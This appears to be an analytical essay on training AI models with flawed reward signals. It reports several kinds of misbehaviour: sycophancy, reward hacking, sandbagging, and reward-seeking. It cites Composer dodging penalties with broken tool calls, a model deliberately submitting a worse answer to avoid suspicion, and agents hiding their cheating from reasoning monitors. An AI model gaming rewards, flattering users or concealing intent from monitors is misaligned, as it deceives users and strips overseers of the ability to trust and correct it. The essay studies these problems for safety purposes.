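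Clarke's account of CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and reward officers, is more encouraging because the manipulation of its figures was discovered. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40%. If the figures had been complete at the start, they would by then have omitted about two-thirds of actual crime. Clarke worried that tampering by machine-learning systems would be harder to catch, because people can't easily interpret them. Rohin Shah disagreed because such systems are far easier to inspect than human brains, but accepted that one system replacing a whole institution might be harder to understand than the institution was.

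Shah thought dependence and resistance mattered most. Neither is much of an obstacle to changing a training signal today, when a company can usually restore last month's model in a day. Researchers can study what companies do with that freedom more easily now than they could in 2019.

### Coding tools that learn from their users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described its methods in unusual detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

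0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's Tab model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs about two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 25, the new one would make 79 and they would still accept about 25, so rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. Programmers got about as much usable code with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement. But under the simplified reward, a suggestion with a security hole gets the same 0.75 as a sound one if the programmer doesn't spot the hole.

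*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source project RLinf, shows how easily others can copy the method. RLinf added feedback reporting to another coding tool and trains directly on the results, without a reward model. It counts a suggestion as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. The model therefore learns that a suggestion was bad if a careful programmer read it for eleven seconds before accepting it, but good if a hasty one accepted it at a glance.

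The venture-capital firm Greylock takes a different view of how much rivals can copy. Its *RL in Real Life* names Cognition and Cursor as early adopters, and argues that when a product learns from its users, its advantage reinforces itself. Greylock invests in start-ups, so it has reason to favor that idea. If it is right, a company with many users has even more to lose by leaving their reactions out of training, and a newcomer that copies the method still won't have the data.

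Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, runs automatic tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

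At that pace Cursor could release more than 30 versions in a week. A week-long safety review would always cover a model that users no longer had. An independent check could still work if it were automatic and finished within hours, or if the company slowed its updates.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In spring 2025 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had given five major updates. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained those updates on several reward signals, which measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked them. OpenAI says more comprehensive signals produce better models, so it is always experimenting with new ones, although "each one has its quirks". This closely matches the premise that developers will use imperfect signals because they help.

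In its April update, OpenAI added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This seemed reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

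*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users. The clear winner was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

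The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI described a vaguer warning, saying its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, the company went with its good numbers despite the unease of a few experienced people.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost immediately. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term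 satisfaction instead.

The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs-up reward because both relied on what users liked in the moment. If users enjoy flattery, training rewards it, and the more flattering model then does better in the test. Revenue can help correct a bad AI grader, as the argument about competitive pressure supposes, but it is much less useful for correcting ratings that come from the same customers.

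OpenAI's coarse check also missed the problem. The company's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Several people had judged the AI's work correctly, so it hadn't become too advanced for people to judge, but OpenAI hadn't given them the power to block the release.

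The severity of the harm is hard to establish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span a much longer period than the few days HH was in use, and we can't tell from such reporting how many of the people would have become ill anyway. But OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

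An ordinary A/B test would probably miss this kind of harm even if the company were looking for it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a company gave the old and new versions to 100,000 people each, about 70 people using the old version would show such signs. If the new version raised the rate by a fifth, 84 people using it would show them, and a gap of 14 is barely more than one standard deviation of chance variation. Among 800 million users, the same increase would affect another 112,000 people. The test would probably detect a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of people giving a thumbs-up, because that gap would be more than four standard deviations.

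Daily visit counts also don't distinguish users who are getting a lot done from users whose mental health or social life is getting worse, whatever the cause. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because troubled people use ChatGPT more.

The version that OpenAI restored was also rather sycophantic, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding. This is a small-scale example of Clarke's point about dependence, because after a few months, removing a flaw by reverting to an older model can also remove improvements that nobody wants to give up.

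Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and affected the whole industry. OpenAI promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, and its next default model, GPT-5, flattered users less and challenged delusions more. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. A memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that OpenAI trained on that figure, but a team with such a goal has an obvious reason to prefer whichever version brings people back.

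### Training on a metric and choosing by it

OpenAI trained the April model on thumbs ratings, but according to public accounts, it used daily return only to compare finished versions. Choosing between versions optimises for a metric much less strongly than training on it does. Picking one of five finalists uses at most 2.3 bits of information, so five such choices a year use about 12. Cursor's Tab gets about 0.8 bits from each suggestion with a one-in-four chance of acceptance, and it may show millions of them a day. Training can teach a model thousands of small habits that please users, while a choice between five versions can only favour habits that one of them already has.

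Flattery is a broad habit, and choosing one candidate model was enough to release it to hundreds of millions of people. Engineers also learn from each chosen model and build the next candidates to resemble it. Over several rounds, a company could get much of the effect of training on users' daily return without ever using it as a reward.

A developer can also use a metric to improve a product without changing the main model. Jackson and colleagues, writing about Tab, report that in 2022 a programmer examined GitHub Copilot, a rival coding tool, and found a small separate model that scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers guessed that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion. They considered a similar filter viable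 but trained the main model instead, because they wanted a more general mechanism that drew on what Tab had already learned about code. A developer that wanted to keep user reactions out of the main model's training could use such a filter and still get part of the benefit.

### Simulated sales, elections and social media

OpenAI changed several things at once in April 2025, so its experience doesn't show the effect of training on approval alone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a cleaner experiment. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. They told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one message.

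El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other method, text feedback, it also learned to predict what each member of the audience had thought. They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to look for misleading or harmful messages. The results for text feedback were:

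| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is for Llama trained with text feedback, and amounts to three or four extra misleading pitches in 1,024. Qwen's pitches became more misleading while its sales hardly improved. The most striking result is Qwen's on social media, where misleading posts rose from about 17 to 49. Llama also became more popular on social media, but its misleading posts fell from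 about 80 to 57, so competing for approval evidently doesn't always make a model less honest.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading sales pitches and populist campaign rhetoric increased again, by 18% and 19% on average. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. El and Zou repeated the measurements by running the GPT-4o check three times, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

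A coarse check would let through most of the false claims. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article had said at least 78. If a company published a million posts and its share of misleading posts rose as much as Qwen's did, it would publish about 31,000 more misleading posts, and a veto on grave harm might not stop any of them. Whether that total counts as grave depends partly on the check's purpose.

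The simulated audience was GPT-4o mini, so the writer may have learned only what persuades that model. El and Zou tested this by showing people pairs of sales descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated rate. The training therefore made the descriptions more persuasive to people too, at least for sales. But these readers never received the product, so they couldn't discover that a case wasn't silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have other sources of information and may punish fabrication, which could make the problem smaller.

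El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. OpenAI rejected the job that used election material, a use that could harm the public, but they found no comparable restriction on training for the more ordinary commercial goals of sales and social media engagement.

### When customers correct the error

Composer's developers make a good case that real customers are a safeguard against cheating. A model that cheats in a simulated environment gets a higher score, but in a real product, according to Jackson and colleagues, cheating annoys people who are trying to get work done, so every attempt serves as a bug report.

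Cursor originally threw out training examples in which its model, Composer, had made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor then began counting those requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed the number of edits falling, and its engineers changed the reward.

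Both tricks quickly made Composer noticeably worse at the job customers were paying for, so Cursor would have wanted to fix them even if it cared only about revenue. Cursor also makes the broader claim that a higher reward by definition means a better model. As its engineers say, this holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". For example, a hidden security flaw can stay in a codebase for years, and a reward for edits that persist would score the flawed edit more highly the longer it stayed.

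Customers correct errors most reliably when they can see the harm, see it soon and suffer it themselves. The buyer of the watch case discovers the problem when the parcel arrives, so the seller could correct for it by training on purchases minus returns. A person whose delusions ChatGPT encourages suffers the harm but may be the last to recognise it. In an election, the candidate is the customer but the voters are misled, so better feedback from candidates would make the problem worse.

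Customer support shows how much depends on who reports the harm. Suppose a retailer pays an AI company $1 for every support ticket that its agent closes. Out of 100 callers, the agent can help 60. It could pass the other 40 to human staff and earn $60, or stall them until 30 give up, and earn $90. A model that trains on closed tickets will learn to stall. The retailer could survey callers afterwards and charge the AI company $3 for each one who still has the problem. If a share q of the 30 reply, stalling them brings in

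30 − 3 × 30q dollars

which is a loss once more than a third reply. If only a fifth do, stalling still earns $12, and the retailer would have to raise the charge above $5 to remove the incentive. Even that would do nothing for somebody whose address the agent had given to a caller, because the retailer surveys only the people who called.

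## What happens when a model is trained hard on a flawed signal

Cursor caught its Composer model making broken tool requests and asking evasive questions because both made it worse at the task Cursor was grading. If flawed signals only damage the graded task, ordinary product tests will find most of the damage, and a coarse check can deal with the occasional disaster. These checks fail if the damage spreads to tasks that nobody graded, or if training also teaches the model to hide it.

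### How quality rises and then falls

Overoptimisation is the simplest kind of damage, because the model gets worse at the graded task while its score keeps improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Paying people to judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked how the larger one scored the results.

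They measured how far training had moved a model by its divergence from the starting model. To calculate this, take each output that the trained model writes, find how many times likelier training has made it, and average the logarithms of those ratios. If d is the square root of the divergence, the true reward under reinforcement learning is roughly

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects the benefit of following the proxy, and β reflects the losses from the proxy's errors. These losses eventually exceed the benefit. A reward of 0 is the starting model's average reward, and each unit is one standard deviation of the true score.

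If α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks when log d = (α − β)/β = 1.5, near d = 4.5. It falls back to its starting level when log d = α/β = 2.5, near d = 12.2. The proxy score rises the whole time, so a developer watching only that score would think training was still helping.

A coarse check would not help much either. One example is a veto that blocks any output as bad as the starting model's worst 1%, assuming quality always follows a bell curve of the same width.

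| Distance d | Average true quality | Outputs the veto blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0.008% |
| 4.5 | 1.79 | 0.002% |
| 8 | 1.35 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.09% |
| 12.2 | 0 | 1% |
| 15 | −1.25 | 14% |

By d = 8 the model has lost a quarter of its improvement, but its average output is still better than about 91% of the starting model's outputs. This decline can happen without any single output looking like a grave failure. The veto rate returns to its original level only once training has erased the entire improvement.

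Independent judges would notice much sooner. In the same example, they would prefer an output from the peak to one from d = 8 about 62% of the time, and a few hundred comparisons would be enough to show the difference. A developer can therefore catch plain overoptimisation with few comparisons if it keeps some judges who can recognise quality out of training.

Gao and colleagues' results also give developers a commercial reason to improve their graders. Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise peak quality from 1.79 to about 3.1. New comparisons should help too. If a developer splits the training into k equal rounds and refits the reward model for each, the formula adds βd log k to the final quality. At d = 8, four rounds would raise quality from 1.35 to 5.8. That figure is probably too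 high, because it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. But the predicted gain helps explain why developers keep paying for new expert judgements.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that length is always good, and the language model will then write answers far longer than any in the data. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall, because under ordinary assumptions true quality would still rise with the proxy score.

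The evidence for these curves is fairly strong. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n selection, d(α − βd), after looking at selections from up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the amount of preference data followed no such simple rule in the original experiments.

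Gao and colleagues' set-up left out two things that could make the problem worse. Their models were too weak to manipulate the grader deliberately, and their substitute for human raters was correct by definition, whereas real raters can be fooled. In an early human-feedback experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the judges who check for overoptimisation are fooled in the same way, their scores will keep rising too.

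### Bad habits that come with good answers

A signal doesn't have to be wrong to teach a bad habit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show this with an equation that biologists use to describe natural selection. Let s be 1 if an output shows some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which a training update changes that output's probability. The change in how common the trait is equals

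ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's outputs agree with whatever the user suggested, and an update makes those outputs 10% likelier and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% of outputs to 55%. The reward need not mention agreement at all. It only has to favour outputs in which agreement happens to be common.

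Soubki and colleagues tested the idea by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned reward only for correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied from 10% to 90% across runs. After 100 updates, covering 1,600 questions, the researchers gave each trained model new questions with wrong hints. The models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

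With four options, following a hint that was right half the time was twice as accurate as guessing. The grader made no mistakes, but it could not tell whether a model had done the arithmetic or copied the hint. A check for grave harm would not block wrong arithmetic. A product test would expose the habit immediately if it included some misleading hints, but someone would have to think of including them.

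A habit is harder to detect when it accompanies better work. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created such a link by training a Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse answers did not. They then had GPT-4.1 rank the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the rankings for ordinary preference training.

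The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%. The test prompts included some without "can you", so the habit evidently spread beyond the cases where the researchers had planted it. Selecting the best of 16 answers, without further training, raised the share from 20% to 60%.

When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings gave the higher score to the one with "AI" 77% of the time. The rankings recorded which answers won but not why, and the reward model learned the opposite preference as a result. Rankings by people produced the same pattern in the data. In 36% of the resulting pairs, the chosen answer contained "AI" and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 1.3%.

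Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Nike and self-preservation. All nine became more common. None of the methods they tried for making preference training more robust fully solved the problem without making the answers worse.

In the main experiment, the trained model's answers also beat the starting model's more often as the bias grew. An A/B test would therefore have favoured the biased version, although it would have detected the problem in Gao and colleagues' overoptimised models. A coarse check would pass every answer that recommends Nike shoes, even if an assistant recommending them to hundreds of millions of people distorted the market.

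When Hahm and colleagues made the biased and unbiased answers about equally good, the bias stopped growing. Their experiment provides little evidence about how often bias and answer quality are linked naturally, but the sycophantic ChatGPT update suggests that raters naturally favor at least one bad habit, flattery. Developers might find other bad habits before they spread by searching for habits common among winning answers, and Hahm and colleagues propose a detection method of roughly this kind.

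### From cheating to reward-seeking

Habits like these could remain separate faults. The more worrying possibility is that a model learns a general strategy of working out what its grader will reward and providing it. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Any successfully trained model does things that earn reward, but a reward-seeking model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

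Ordinary tests can't easily detect reward-seeking, because if a grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one will both be honest. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving copies of one model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise they had made to a supervisor.

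Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

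A second set of tests used harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI. When the documents described a conflict only between the preferences of users and OpenAI, the results changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at following any document they trained on.

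Learning to cheat seems to encourage reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests. The belief about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 points on average and the cheating version's by 86. They cite 2025 research in which models trained on obvious reward hacking misbehaved more on prompts unlike those in training.

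One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit or request the cheating that the developer expects. The model is then less likely to learn that earning reward means defying instructions. Højmark and colleagues warn that models trained this way can still behave badly in new situations. The method also leaves the flawed reward in place, so it does not stop the model from learning to cheat.

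The o3 versions tested had no safety training, so a released model might behave differently. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The larger change was the fall to 9% when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. This is partly encouraging, because it means a better reward could quickly improve the model's conduct, but honesty that depends on a belief about the grader may disappear when no grader is present.

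*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and did not find the same increase in reward-seeking. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or o3's training may have had some unusual feature. Either way, reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, and developers may be able to find out which kinds of training avoid it.

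### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

Working out what the grader rewards helps a model in nearly every training environment, while a trick learned in one environment often fails in the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Shlegeris, who doubted that bad rewards had an overwhelming effect on motives, is a co-author.

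*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a simplified model. Reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

For example, suppose a trick suited to one environment starts with a weight of 1 in 100, and reward-seeking starts with a weight of 1 in a million. Each update multiplies the weight of any strategy that earns reward by 1.01. After 1,000 updates in that environment alone, both weights have grown about 21,000-fold, so the trick is still 10,000 times more likely than reward-seeking.

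If the same 1,000 updates are spread over 20 environments, each with its own trick, each trick gets only 50 updates and grows 1.6-fold, to a weight of about 0.016. Reward-seeking earns reward in all 20 environments, so it still grows 21,000-fold, to about 0.021, and overtakes every trick.

Honestly trying to do the task is also a general strategy, and it probably starts out much more common. If every grader is accurate, reward-seeking doesn't become more common relative to honest work. If 10% of the updates come from faulty graders that reward only reward-seeking, it becomes 2.7 times as common relative to honest work over 1,000 updates. If only 1% do, its relative frequency rises by 10%. Anthropic's April 2026 review flagged a similar share of its environments, although not every fault it found would reward cheating.

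This adds a missing mechanism to the argument about competitive pressure. A developer that adds every useful signal also makes its training more varied, which could make reward-seeking more common even if the new graders were no worse than the old ones. This is mainly a theoretical prediction so far. Training on many kinds of task also gives a model less opportunity to rely on a narrow habit like copying hints. That makes the model a better product, which gives developers another reason to want variety.

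### How the damage can stay hidden

A reward-seeking model may do well on a safety test because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour there. In one of the examples Højmark and colleagues give from their tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict between users and the grader as a test and submitted code that followed the users' preference.

Models can also disguise the results of cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos, in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution. In its reasoning, the model wrote that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

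That model wrote down its plan, where a monitor could find it. The two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined did not always do so. They reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of the test transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model took such actions without writing about the grader. Training can widen this gap between written reasoning and actions. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained against a reasoning monitor kept cheating but stopped stating its intentions.

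Fixing each failure as it appears may not remove the cause. If a reward-seeking model lies on a coding task and the developer penalises the lie, the model may learn only that graders penalise lies on coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which alignment training carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses a wider set of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation, and gives some grounds for optimism. A model that wants reward for its present task has little reason to behave well for years while waiting for a chance to take over. It also has no natural loyalty to other copies of itself, and might report one for cheating if that earned a reward. An AI monitor could therefore work even if both it and the model it watched were seeking reward. But Redwood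 Research expects such monitors to become unreliable once models are capable enough to pose the greatest danger.

Its greater near-term concern is work that is good only in the parts someone might check. Safety research is harder to check than capability research, so a company could get useful capability research and convincing but poor safety research from the same model.

### Whether present checks would detect a higher risk

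Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment limited to particular situations is low. The limitations it lists include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some kinds of situation-specific misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

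METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was probably low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

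This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. A closer look at the company's data might have made the reviewers either more or less confident.

Their doubt about detection matters because a clean result from a weak check is poor evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones would pass the checks, passing lowers that chance only to 7.6%. If instead only 10% of dangerous models would pass, passing lowers it to 1.2%. A company that didn't know how often its checks missed dangerous models would not know which figure was right.

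Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the related point that it is hard to tell from the alignment benchmarks companies publish whether training made a model safer or just taught it to game the benchmark. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish the two, because it measures how behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about the grader instead of relying on a single score.

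Even a threshold defined in advance can be hard to apply. METR had much greater access to the company's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and it also judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. That threshold concerns models' capabilities, which are usually easier to measure than how they would behave when nobody is checking.

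### What would decide between the two sides

The early-warning argument works well for plain overoptimisation, because quality falls gradually, independent judges can see the decline, and a developer that ignores it loses customers. Reward-seeking also gives the argument some support, since researchers found this behaviour in o3 before it had caused a catastrophe. Redwood Research expects developers to notice most such behaviour at first, but thinks it may never look incriminating enough to make them stop and deal with the cause. People can also see a warning without understanding it, as happened at OpenAI with its agents' message board before the Hugging Face attack.

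The argument is weaker where bad habits accompany better work, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, or where a model behaves well because it expects to be checked. The developer may then see rising quality and fewer warning signs, with no milder failure to prompt a repair. These experiments show that the usual measurements could miss the remaining bad behavior if it grew into grave harm, but they don't show that it would.

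A direct test would train several copies of one capable model on the same large and varied set of tasks. One copy would have graders that experts had checked thoroughly. The others would have known faults in 5%, 10% or 20% of their graders. A team that didn't know which copy was which would then run product tests and a coarse check, as a careful company would, and repair every failure it found until all the copies passed.

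A second team would give the copies unfamiliar tasks in which a serious violation, such as stealing a password, would help them succeed and nothing suggested that anyone would check. If the copies trained with faulty graders behaved no worse than the clean one, the ordinary repairs would have fixed the cause, and the early-warning argument would be well supported. If those copies had passed every check but committed more of these violations than the clean one, the damage would have spread undetected. Developers would then have good reason to keep unreliable graders out of training, even when those graders made the product better.

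The second team would need about 9,000 trials per copy to distinguish a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, with a gap three times the standard error. Capable models might also recognise the set-up as a test, in which case good behaviour would prove little. The team would also have to repeat the test at several stages of training. In o3, the belief about the grader made a difference of only 16 points at the early stage, so a team that had stopped there might have concluded that there was little to worry about.

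## When developers have left a useful signal unused

If the strong form of the pressure argument is right, competing developers will train on every signal that makes a model more useful. A single clear exception would disprove this form, though a weaker version might survive. The best candidate for an exception is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A grader that read this reasoning could penalise a bad plan before the model acted on it, and in Baker and colleagues' experiment such a penalty made the agent more capable for a while. Yet OpenAI and Google say they don't reward or penalise written reasoning, and Anthropic treats it as an error when its own training does so.

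### What developers have said about written reasoning

The policy arose from a practical need to see how models cheat during training. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that the two coding cheats its reasoning monitor caught had affected nearly all of the agent's training environments. Engineers can repair the tasks if they can read the model's plans to cheat, but they would lose this information if a penalty taught the model to hide those plans, as happened in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

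In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The group included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah, but the recommendation was non-binding.

OpenAI has the clearest policy. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, its staff write that the company has maintained a policy against directly grading a model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), and still aims to avoid doing so. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use an accident at Google to explain why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

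Anthropic has been less consistent. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company had unclear priorities about preserving chain-of-thought monitorability when it trained Claude Opus 4. This was not a top priority later either, because Anthropic's risk report relied little on monitorability.

These are company policies, so each company can change its own. They also help only if somebody reads the reasoning. OpenAI has said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the agents behind the Hugging Face attack, but the monitor wasn't running on them.

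### Three accidents

All three companies have graded reasoning by mistake. In Google's case, a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to a model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa report that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and wasn't part of any production model. The 61% refers to how often words related to hacking appeared, while features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so it's fairly likely that the penalty caused the change.

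If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would take 126 at the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would rise from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

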